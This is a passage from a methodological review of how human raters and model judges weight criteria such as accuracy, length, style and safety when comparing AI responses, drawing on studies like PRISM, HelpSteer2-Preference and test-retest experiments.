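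The team tried to push people towards one of two rules, partial return or regret. Partial return is the points the van collects on the path itself. Regret is how much the path lowers the best final score the van could still reach. Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination and loses a point with each move. On one path it makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, while on the other it makes three moves towards the destination.

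| | Detour for the coin | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
| Best points still to come | 42 | 48 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

Partial return ranks the detour above the direct path, and regret reverses that order. When both paths start from the same square, regret gives equal weight to the points so far and the points still to come, while partial return gives the points still to come no weight. Moving people from one rule to the other therefore means changing the weight they give to the points still to come.

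The team tried three interventions. In the first, it displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. In the second, it trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, with practice pairs and feedback. In the third, it changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the target rule.

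| Intervention | People per group | Target rule | Control group | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39–43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train people, then test them in a different game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
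| Reword the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the quantity had large effects for both rules. Training had large effects for partial return, but the trained groups also got a different question. The controls were asked which path they preferred, while people trained on partial return were asked which path had "the highest score so far". The partial return result shows that people can apply a rule when asked to, even one they only partly agree with. When asked afterwards how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, people trained on partial return averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. People trained on regret averaged 6.3 for their own rule.

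The effect of rewording is much less certain. The team assigned people to groups at random, but its significance tests treated every choice as independent. If people's own rates of agreement vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of nine has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The 10-point effect of rewording and the 7-point effect of training on regret could then be due to chance. The 22- and 26-point effects of training on partial return would still be unlikely to be due to chance.

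The team also excluded many people for poor comprehension or inattention, including 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment. In the first training experiment, it excluded 9 of 19 controls but only 1 of 11 people trained on regret. Such uneven exclusions may have made the groups less comparable than they were at assignment.

Labels that followed the target rule more closely usually led to better reward functions. However, training on partial return produced labels that fitted the rule well but a reward function that performed poorly, probably because the dataset had too few pairs in which one path reached the destination early. Adding 50 artificial pairs of that kind improved the results.

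The partial return and regret rules don't carry over to judging text. Two complete answers to a prompt leave nothing still to come, so both rules would give the same ranking. Rating paths in the game is also easier than rating text, because anyone can work out a path's score by counting squares. A rater told to put truthfulness above helpfulness has to spot any false claims, decide how helpful each answer is and then combine the two judgements.

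Practice with feedback seems to change choices more than wording alone does, and this may carry over. Beliefs about the purpose of the task can also matter. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their choices when they believed they were training an AI.

### Judges with criteria but no weights

Instructions are much easier to vary with model judges than with human raters. People remember the instruction they had before, so each version usually needs new raters. A model judge can rate the same pair under every version with no memory of the earlier ones.

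*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, kept the instructions constant and examined how judges combined several criteria. It used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. Each judge gave a verdict on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then an overall verdict. The prompt had no instructions on how much each criterion should count. The four judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date.

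The models' style scores correlated almost perfectly with their overall scores, and Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges reweight the criteria, "all but ignoring some". But a correlation isn't a weight. Their own analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgements makes it possible to estimate what correlations a judge with equal weights would produce:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Expected under equal weights |
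|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.82 |
| Completeness | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Correctness | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Safety | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The comparison is rough, because the observed correlations describe whole models and the expected ones describe single judgements. Still, equal weights would give conciseness a correlation about as low as the one observed, because correctness, completeness and style scores rise and fall together, while concise answers tend to score slightly lower on completeness and style. The low correlation is therefore not evidence that the judges neglected conciseness.

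Equal weights explain the figure for style less easily. The judges may have given style a large weight, or their general liking for an answer may have raised its style score, which psychologists call a halo effect. The prompt told judges to mark down long lists and generic introductions, yet the team describes the answers of one top-scoring model as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite". Style was also the last criterion before the overall verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs to avoid halo effects.

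Feuer and colleagues also planted faults in one model's answers. A wrong fact lowered its score by 13%, repetitive vocabulary by 8%, drastic shortening by 63% and a sarcastic tone by 96%. The faults differed greatly in size, since the team changed only one fact in each answer but made the whole text sarcastic. The shortening prompt also asked for "helpful tips" to be removed, so some of that penalty may be for incompleteness. The judges seemed lenient about errors, but the experiment can't show whether they would have followed an instruction to put correctness first.

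### Instructions with numbers

Some prompts state the weights. *Taming Variability* (2025) gives a judge of short answers weights of 0.60 for correctness, 0.20 for faithfulness, 0.15 for completeness and 0.05 for clarity, and the judge returns one score out of 100. We can't tell from that score alone whether the judge used the weights.

Another approach takes the weighting away from the judge. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research assistants, the judge marks each criterion as pass or fail, and a formula applies weights chosen by annotators. A report that passes criteria with weights of 3 and 1 but fails one with a weight of 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67. The formula ensures that the chosen weights apply, so only the marks need checking. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compared a judge's marks with those of three psychologists on 1,080 items and found exact agreement on 91.8%. The most common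 disagreement was that the judge gave full credit where the psychologists gave half.

Even with fixed weights, a criterion's influence on which report scores higher may not be proportional to its weight. If nearly every report passes the criterion with a weight of 3, it will rarely decide between two reports.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, have GPT-4o choose the weights as well as the scores. Their aim is to train assistants that work with images and text to balance helpfulness and safety differently for different requests. The judge scores six responses from −2 to 2 on helpfulness and on harmlessness, then picks one of five pairs of weights:

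| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | The request is completely harmless |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | The request is mostly harmless |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The request is a grey area and the responses present a dilemma |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | The request clearly involves some risk |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | The request is for something dangerous, illegal or severely unethical |

Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and response B scores 0 and 1. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, A wins by 1.1 to 0.3. With the weights reversed, B wins by 0.7 to −0.1. The result also depends on the scales. A bare refusal gets −1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, so with those reversed weights it scores −0.3 and loses to A, the mildly harmful answer.

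The judge gives no overall verdict to compare with the weights it chose. It also repeats its scoring five times, and the software then moves the weights by a random amount towards the criterion the judge scored more consistently. A criterion can therefore lose weight because it is hard to judge, even if it is just as important.

To test obedience, researchers could assign the weights themselves and ask for an overall verdict. They would need many pairs like A and B, in which the criteria conflict. The criterion scores should come from people or from separate requests to the judge, so that the overall verdict can't influence them. A regression of the verdicts on the score differences then gives a weight on helpfulness and a weight on harmlessness for each version of the instruction. The ratio between them shouldn't depend on how noisy the judge is overall. These results are invented:

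| Instructed weights | Ratio if the judge obeys | Judge that ignores the numbers | Judge that follows them partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2.33 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

A single row isn't enough to show whether a judge follows the instructed weights. When the instruction is 0.7 and 0.3, the judge that ignores the numbers still favours helpfulness, and only the other rows show that it ignores them. The judge that partly follows the instructions moves in the right direction, but the logarithm of its ratio changes by only 41% of the instructed amount.

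### Why an instruction fails

Suppose the guidelines tell raters to put accuracy first and the weight on accuracy doesn't change. The raters may have ignored the instruction. They may have misread it, perhaps taking "accuracy" to mean a precise and confident tone. Or they may have tried to follow it but failed to notice the errors. The overall choices look the same in all three cases, but they should respond differently to further changes in the task:

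| Change to the task | Ignored | Misread | Errors not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay raters for following the instruction | Weight rises | Little change | Little change |
| Explain the criterion with worked examples | Little change | Weight rises | Little change |
| Mark the false sentence and give a source | Little change | Little change | Weight rises |

Real results will be less clear, because payment may make raters look harder for errors and marking an error suggests that it matters. Displaying partial return in the van game was ambiguous in the same way, since it gave people the number and implied that they should use it. Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the marking and the instruction independently across four groups. If marking the errors raises the weight on accuracy to the same level with and without the instruction, the instruction has no effect even on raters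 who can see the errors.

Separate scores for each criterion also help, because a rater who gives a false answer full marks for accuracy has missed the error or misunderstood the criterion. However, *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that judges can check format or length almost without error but are less reliable on tone and helpfulness.

Two of these failures probably occurred in the van game. In a version with tunnels that led to random places, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van would end up, including by luck. People's choices moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, so they probably read the question differently than the team intended. In the different game, people trained on regret agreed with their rule more than those trained on partial return did (6.6 against 4.8 out of 7), but felt less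 able to work it out (4.6 against 6.0). This suggests that the problem was difficulty more than unwillingness, although the controls already followed regret 72.9% of the time, which left less room to improve.

The instruction to disregard length left at least 97% of model judges' decisions unchanged. This result is harder to classify. The judges may have ignored the instruction, or they may have been choosing longer answers for their content, in which case obeying it would have changed few decisions. Testing them on pairs in which one answer is padded with repetition would help separate these explanations.

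Results for model judges may not hold for people. People may follow a rating instruction less well than a model because they get bored after many pairs, or better because they can ask what it means and learn from practice. A direct test with people need not be very large. If raters vary as much as in the van game calculation and each judges 50 pairs, about 24 raters per instruction would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift in their choices.

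## Comparing raters' choices with what they say they value

Raters follow instructions but also bring their own priorities, which a developer can ask them about. For more than half a century, psychologists have compared the priorities people state with the weights implied by their judgements, and their methods can be applied to AI responses almost unchanged.

### The lens model and policy capturing

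The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens. The judge can't observe the quality that matters and has to infer it from visible cues that are only loosely related to it. Kenneth Hammond applied the idea to expert judgement in the 1950s. In the Moon pair, a rater who doesn't know whether the far side gets sunlight can't tell whether response A is accurate. The rater can see that A is longer than B, describes a mechanism and is confidently worded, and may conclude from these cues that A is more accurate.

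In policy capturing, the judge assesses many cases in which the cues vary, and the analyst regresses the assessments on the cues. According to Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, such regressions predicted outcomes better than the judges they were fitted to. According to the paper's subtitle, even random linear models beat real judges, which is another reason not to infer from a model's good predictions that its weights are correct.

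Researchers measure self-insight by comparing the captured weights with the weights that judges report. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early comparisons in 1971 and concluded that people overstate their reliance on minor cues and understate their reliance on the few that dominate their judgements. For example, a rater might say that accuracy, tone, structure and length all matter somewhat, when accuracy and length determine nearly all of the rater's choices.

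Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty's 1992 study tested whether people could recognise their own captured policy in a set of them. Many could, which suggests that people know more about their weights than they manage to put into numbers. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis covers 249 judgement tasks from 86 articles, but it mainly concerns how well judgements match outcomes, so it is weaker evidence on self-insight than its size suggests. Drawing on this literature, Chen and colleagues describe self-insight as real but partial and dependent on how researchers measure it.

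A mistaken report may also matter less than it seems to. Suppose accuracy and length, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.6. A rater claims weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on length, but the rater's choices show weights of 1 and 2. Although the rater has the order of importance backwards, the scores from the two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.80 if the attributes were uncorrelated. Hardly anyone would notice the mistake except on pairs where the longer answer is less accurate.

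Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson went further in 1977, arguing that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements and explain them with theories about what ought to matter. In one study, shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. On this view, raters explain their choices accurately only when their theories happen to be right.

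Under the lens model, a rater's stated criteria can differ from the weights inferred from their choices without either being wrong. Suppose a rater chooses only by how accurate each answer seems, and longer answers seem more accurate. A regression on length and true accuracy will give length a positive weight, but the rater will say that only accuracy mattered. The regression measures the effect of the cues, whereas the rater describes the impression those cues produced.

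### What PRISM's participants rewarded

Chen and colleagues applied policy capturing to AI responses using the PRISM data from late 2023. After the survey described earlier, the participants held 7,978 conversations in which they rated 29,347 first responses from 21 models. For each of seven qualities in the survey, the team built a text proxy, a number computed from the text to stand in for a quality that is hard to measure. They added five features that were not in the survey, such as length.

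They then regressed the ratings on all twelve features, with constants for each conversation, model and screen position. The table gives the weight on each text proxy, in rating points per standard deviation. The last column shows how closely each proxy tracked participants' own ratings of their chosen response on the quality it stands for, where 0 means no association.

| Quality in the survey | Text proxy | Weight | Association with perceived quality |
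|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 | 0.01 |
| Well written and coherent | Few cut-offs, repetitions and invented lines of dialogue | +1.58 | 0.09 |
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the participant's self-description | +0.83 | 0.02 |
| Gives several viewpoints | Words such as "critics" and "debate" | +0.65 | 0.08 |
| Safe | Caveats and warnings | +0.05 | −0.01 |
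| Creative | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 | 0.01 |

The weight on length was 5.56 points, larger than any of these. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and refusals or disclaimers about being an AI subtracted 2.14. The five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven text proxies did.

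The weight on length comes from unusually short answers. The median response had 57 words, and about one in eight broke off mid-sentence because of an output limit. Preferring 100 words to 50 under those conditions doesn't imply preferring 1,000 to 500. In later turns, when participants compared two responses from the same model, the weight was only 1.84. The weight rose by 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics.

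Participants also found longer responses more "factual and informative." The survey item combined two qualities, and longer responses often do contain more information, so participants may not have mistaken length for truth.

### Do stated priorities predict the weights?

Most participants gave most qualities high scores, so Chen and colleagues converted the scores into relative priorities. They subtracted the participant's average from each score and divided the result by the participant's standard deviation. For example, someone who gave the seven qualities 95, 95, 90, 90, 80, 75 and 70 has an average of 85 and a standard deviation of 10. Their relative priorities are +1, +1, +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1 and −1.5, which add up to zero.

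The next step lets each weight vary with the matching priority:

weight = β + γ × relative priority

Here β is the weight for someone with a relative priority of 0, and γ is how much the weight rises for each unit of relative priority. For helpfulness, β was about 3.7 and γ was 0.69. The weight on relevance to the prompt is therefore about 4.4 for a participant with a relative priority of +1 and about 3.0 for one with −1. If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive for most qualities.

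Helpfulness was the exception. Across all seven text proxies, the average γ was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. On its own, this average would suggest that stated priorities barely predict what people reward.

The team then measured the same qualities in two other ways. One was a weighted mix of all twelve features, with weights chosen to predict how participants perceived each quality. The other ignored the text and, for each of the 21 models, averaged how strongly participants perceived each quality in the responses they had chosen from that model. The team computed these averages from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half. They also removed the part of each rater's perceptions that the rater's own priorities predicted, since someone who cares about safety may see more of it in a response.

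| Measure of the qualities | Average γ, all three in one regression | Average γ, separate regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxies | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Mix of twelve features | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model | 0.85 | 0.93 |

When models were measured by how other people perceived them, stated priorities did predict what people rewarded. People who ranked safety relatively high gave relatively high ratings to models that others saw as safe. The estimates of γ were 1.50 for helpfulness and 0.88 for safety, but the estimate for values, 0.17, is indistinguishable from zero. The average of 0.85 is small on a 100-point scale.

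The seven profiles have an average correlation of 0.92 across models, so a model that people see as safe tends to seem helpful and well written too. Participants might therefore have been rewarding good models in general. To check, the team mismatched the priorities and perceptions, such as by pairing the priority on safety with perceived creativity. The average γ over six such mismatches was −0.06, and the largest was 0.28, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairing.

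The method partly explains this result. Each participant's relative priorities add up to zero, so a positive association in the correct pairing tends to produce slightly negative ones in the mismatched pairings, and a mismatched average near zero is unsurprising. The largest mismatched association is more informative, because it was less than a third of the association in the correct pairing. In a separate check, the team removed the quality that all seven profiles share, and γ stayed positive at 0.29 (standard error 0.08).

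### Why the gap depends on the measure

The text proxies would probably have given a result near zero even if participants knew their own priorities perfectly. The safety proxy counts caveats, which a harmless recipe doesn't need and a dangerous one can include. The factuality proxy scores a false date as highly as a true one, and it would miss the mistake about sunlight in the Moon pair.

The best proxies had an association of only about 0.09 with the perceived quality. If γ is 0.85 for the perceived quality itself, a rough estimate of γ for such a proxy is 0.09 × 0.85 ≈ 0.08. That is about one standard error of the average in the table, so the study couldn't have distinguished it from zero.

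Moving from text proxies to perceptions also meant moving from measures of individual responses to averages over each model's chosen responses. The perceptions may have done better simply because averaging over many people reduces noise. They also don't describe the particular response a rater saw, which could be reckless even if people generally see the model as cautious.

The mix of twelve features could have distinguished between these explanations, because it describes individual responses but draws on perceptions. However, its γ of 0.33 fell between the other two and was not clearly different from either. It was also a poor measure, correlating at only 0.01 to 0.12 with perceptions in the other half of the participants. To distinguish between the explanations, people who don't know the ratings or the raters' priorities would need to annotate each response for accuracy, safety and so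 on. Until then, the results show that the size of the gap between stated and implicit priorities depends on the measure, but not exactly why.

### Requests, reasons and predictions

Participants also commented on their conversations in their own words, and Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. They scored each participant by the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers, minus the share with a request for longer ones. Moving this score from 0 to 1 lowered the weight on length by 6.16 points. Someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would have a weight of about 2.5 instead of 5.6.

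The pattern also held when the team used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven surveyed qualities did not predict their weight on length, and adding these priorities to the regression left the effect of the requests almost unchanged. Participants seem to know something about their taste for length that is not captured by a survey of abstract qualities.

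The evidence is limited because the rules missed about four fifths of the requests, and around a quarter of those they flagged were false alarms. They flagged at least one request for longer answers from 24% of participants but a request for shorter ones from only 7%, so the result is probably better evidence about people who want detail than about people who want brevity. The kind of question could also be a common cause, since someone who regularly asks complicated questions may both request more detail and reward it without generally liking long answers.

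The reasons participants gave for particular choices were less informative about the text. After each conversation, participants rated their chosen first response on each quality, then rated how much that quality had influenced their choice. When they rated a response one standard deviation higher on a quality, they rated that quality's influence 0.55 standard deviations higher. Without controlling for perceptions, a one standard deviation increase in the matching text proxy went with a 0.03 standard deviation increase in rated influence, and the same increase in length went with 0.05.

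Participants gave the two ratings together, and the wording was almost identical ("This response…" and "I chose this response…"). Someone who has just given a response 90 for factuality may feel obliged to say that factuality mattered. The reasons tracked the named quality much more closely than the other qualities, so a general good impression is an unlikely explanation. However, a wish to be consistent would produce the same pattern.

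None of this helped much with predicting individual choices. A regression that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Letting the weights on text features vary with stated priorities lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points, and using the perceptions of each model instead raised it by 0.02. The largest gain was 0.13 points, or about one extra correct answer in 770 pairs, and came from adding either participants' comments or their past liking for particular models. Adding demographic information and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 points.

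### Stable differences that are hard to measure

The random slopes that Chen and colleagues fitted suggest that people differ in how much weight they give to length, so a lack of variation is probably not why predictions fail to improve. With ratings scaled to each person's own spread, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers.

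The team also split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the participant's weights in each half. If people's weights are stable, someone with a large weight on a feature in one half should also have a large weight on it in the other. The correlation between halves averaged 0.021 over the twelve features, which looks like strong evidence that there are no stable differences between participants.

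However, each half contains only about three conversations, with fewer than four ratings each. When the team simulated data with the fitted amount of stable variation, the correlation for length was still only 0.044. At that correlation, the error in each estimate is nearly five times the typical difference between people. If errors shrink with more data in the usual way, raising the correlation to 0.5 would take about 22 times as many conversations in each half, or around 60.

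Suppose a statistician has a thousand coins, bent to different degrees, and flips each one six times. The totals will spread out more than they would for fair coins, so the statistician can tell that the coins differ. But six flips are too few to show which coins are bent, and flipping each coin six more times would give quite different totals.

The evidence for stable differences depends on the statistical model. For length, the test statistic was 103, compared with less than 8 in every dataset simulated without stable differences. But a method with fewer assumptions gave an interval that included zero. Even real differences may be hard to use. *PRISM-X*, which brought back 530 participants two years later, found only marginal gains from training on one person's preferences.

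### Written justifications

PRISM's participants scored reasons that the researchers had written. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators explained their choices in their own words. Three to five annotators usually judged each pair, and each wrote a justification, on average about 100 words long. A language model then classified 6,618 of these justifications by topic.

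| Topic | Share of justifications that mention it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |
| Style | 5.9% |
| Sycophancy | 1.4% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators rarely mention style and sycophancy because the guidelines told them to focus on substance. But counting mentions doesn't measure weights. An annotator may mention correctness in every justification, even when both answers are correct, and a confident tone can make an answer seem correct without the annotator noticing the tone. Only 0.3% of the justifications mentioned authoritativeness, which was among the stronger predictors of choice in Sharma and colleagues' regression on Anthropic's data.

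"Style" also has a narrow meaning here, covering friendliness, humour, persuasiveness and similar qualities, but not length or formatting. The annotators had not written the prompts, so sycophantic responses did not flatter them. Annotators who nonetheless favoured responses that agreed with the user would be unlikely to give that as a reason to an employer who had asked for correct answers.

The guidelines may have shaped the justifications more than the choices. They rank instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and they include model justifications for annotators to imitate. An analyst could still use *HelpSteer2-Preference* to test whether the choices followed this ranking, because the annotators also scored each response for correctness, verbosity and other qualities. Regressing the choices on these scores would give weights to compare with both the guidelines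 and the justifications. This would be closer to a test against issued guidelines than hh-rlhf or PKU-SafeRLHF allows, although the scores and the choices came from the same people.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to choose between responses. A model that learned from the choices alone scored 90.0 on the original version of RewardBench, compared with 88.1 for one that learned to write the justification before the verdict. In this case, having the annotators' reasons didn't make their choices easier to learn from. This doesn't show that the justifications were wrong, because writing an explanation is a harder task and the dataset was small.

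### Readers' tastes

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) conclude that stated preferences had limited use in predicting which passages readers chose. Stated priorities might have been more useful for fiction than for factual questions, because people differ more in their taste in fiction than in wanting a correct answer. The researchers surveyed 60 people about their reading, then had each person choose one passage from each of 100 pairs of 150-word passages. They report that a model trained on one reader's own choices predicted 75.8% of that reader's remaining choices, while the best model that used the survey reached 62.4%.

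That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of a reader's own choices. The 75.8% comes from tests of ten pairs each. The team tested the model after each of ten training rounds and reported the best accuracy. If they picked the best round separately for each test, luck would raise the score considerably. A model that guessed at random, with fresh guesses each round, would average about 74%. The actual inflation is smaller because successive rounds of real training resemble one another, but the table shows a suspicious pattern.

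| Model | Personal information | Accuracy | Best round chosen on ten-pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | Own choices | 75.8% | Yes |
| Neural network | Own choices | 71.2% | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Own choices | 62.4% | No |
| Prompted language model | Profile written from own choices | 61.4% | No |
| Logistic regression with weights predicted from the survey | Survey answers | 62.4% | No, used much larger tests |

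The logistic regression on a reader's own choices did no better than the one that used the survey. This comparison isn't fair either, because the survey model also learned from other readers' choices and could have reached 62.4% partly by learning what most people like. Chung and colleagues don't report how the survey model did without the survey answers. *LiteraryTaste* therefore leaves open how much the stated preferences add and how far they fall short of a reader's own choices.

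The survey and the choices also concerned different things. Readers said how much they value a gripping plot or rich characters, but 150 words give little room for either. Where the two overlapped, they sometimes agreed. For example, all nine readers in one group said they liked crime, mystery or thrillers, and their choices showed a strong preference for suspense.

Some preferences may be hard to put into words, and a survey that offers readers a list of qualities can only capture preferences for qualities on the list. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) introduces a dataset of 317 million judgements from creative fields, built to help study tacit preferences. The paper defines creative fields as those where people such as editors and juries decide what is valuable without criteria fixed in advance.

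### Poor self-insight, poor measures or invented reasons

The PRISM results give little support to poor self-insight, the explanation people usually give first. Participants' priorities predicted their ratings once the team measured qualities as people perceive them, and their requests about length predicted how much they rewarded length. But neither result is a classic test of self-insight, which compares the weights people state with the weights in their ratings. That comparison isn't possible for length because PRISM's survey had no question about how much length matters. Such a question would be easy to add, and Chen and colleagues recommend asking directly about length and other visible features.

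Mismatched measures best explain the near-zero result on text proxies, because most of the proxies had little to do with what participants perceived. But they don't explain everything, since stated priorities added only 0.02 percentage points to prediction accuracy even when the team paired them with perceptions of each model. Better measures of individual responses might raise this figure, but it is also possible that people's priorities are too similar, or matter too little compared with the quality of the answer, to change many choices.

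People may construct reasons after they choose, which is a more serious concern for written justifications than for surveys taken before any choice. In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other face. Many didn't notice and explained a choice they had not made. Raters who can see which response they picked could similarly write a sensible defence of it, regardless of what had swayed them. Agreement between written explanations and discovered features, as in Community Alignment, doesn't rule this out, because a defence written afterwards would also mention how the two responses differ.

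Researchers could test whether a rater's justifications reveal anything that an outsider couldn't work out from the response pairs and the rater's choices. They could show the same pairs to new people, tell them which response the rater chose, and ask them to guess the rater's reasons. The justifications reveal something more if they predict the rater's other choices better than the guesses do, but not if the guesses predict those choices equally well.

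## Whether weights are stable over time and shared between raters

All the methods so far assume that a rater has stable weights. But a rater might prefer longer answers on Monday and more accurate ones on Thursday. A regression on Monday's choices would produce a weight on length, and its output would not show that the weight had changed by Thursday.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

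Survey researchers have known of this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many people seemed to have answered without having an opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder case, the constructed preference, in which people have relevant concerns but form a judgement on the spot from whichever ones come to mind. For example, a rater might choose the accurate response to the Moon question just after noticing a false claim in another answer, but choose the fuller response after reading several curt replies.

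Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that both problems affect ratings of AI responses, especially on questions of value. They recommend test-retest designs, in which raters judge some items a second time after a delay. Changing the wording or order on some of the repeats helps to separate the cases:

| | Same item, same presentation | Same item, new wording or order |
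|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Near chance | Near chance |
| Constructed preference | Fairly consistent if the context is similar | Often changes |
| Settled preference | Consistent | Consistent |

The categories overlap in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a very unstable constructed preference can look exactly like a non-attitude.

If a rater changes their answer when shown the same pair again, that is only weak evidence that their weights have changed, because even a rater with stable weights won't always choose the same response. With the weights used earlier, 1.2 on accuracy and 0.6 on length, a rater picks each Moon response half the time, so two choices on that pair would differ half the time. If the responses were equally long, the rater would pick the more accurate one 77% of the time, and two choices would still match only 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²).

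### Repeating the same choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how assistants use what they remember about a user, includes a small test-retest study. Ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, with an interval of about 57% to 79% from sampling error alone. If we ignore the option to call a pair equal, we would expect 68% from people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time. That is close to the settled rater in the example, so the result doesn't show that these people lacked settled weights.

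Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the team tested its models only on pairs marked "much better". Projects that discard preference strength therefore lose a simple way to find unstable labels.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger study in which participants decided which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed on eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

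When people saw the same pair repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. At 20%, two answers from the same person would match about 68% of the time, the same rate as in the study of AI responses. People were least consistent when several features favoured each patient. Those choices may have been close calls, which would produce inconsistent answers even if nobody's weights changed.

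Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate set of weights to each person's choices in each session and compared their predictions. With only sixty choices to estimate eight weights, the sets would differ somewhat even for someone whose weights never changed. The timing of the sessions gives better evidence of real change, because estimation error shouldn't grow with the number of days between them. Agreement between the predictions fell only slightly as the gap grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller forerunner with ten sessions over two weeks, also found that models fitted to different sessions made different predictions.

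Some people seemed to change more than others. The team split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and on the stability of their fitted weights. The 147 people above the median on both came to rely more on their most important features over time. The 153 people below it on both appeared to keep changing the importance they gave each feature. However, the measure of that change adds up the differences between successive sessions, so it can only rise, even if every difference is estimation error. Firmer evidence of change is that models trained on one session usually predicted this group's choices less well as time passed.

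It isn't obvious how a developer should handle such changes. People who simplify their decisions may be tired, in which case their earlier choices are a better guide, or they may have worked out what matters to them, in which case their later choices are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, so they need to ask people why they changed.

Asking raters why a weight changed has its own problems, because people can justify choices they did not make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected response as the one they had picked and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91% of 200 swaps. One had chosen an explanation linking the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the substituted response for its accuracy even though it called Lucifer a planet.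 Participants may have had a real preference and forgotten which text they chose, since they could no longer see both, but their justifications would still be poor evidence of why a weight had changed.

### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Two figures that Ghafouri and colleagues report on the effects of inconsistency need correcting. They report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moves average ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

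The first analysis used 683 pairs from PRISM in which the same participant had scored almost the same material twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (19.9%). Of those 136, 44 had exactly the same prompt, response and model. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A robustness check on nearly 44,000 pairs gives a rate of about 55%, but that pool probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which a participant can score differently without being inconsistent.

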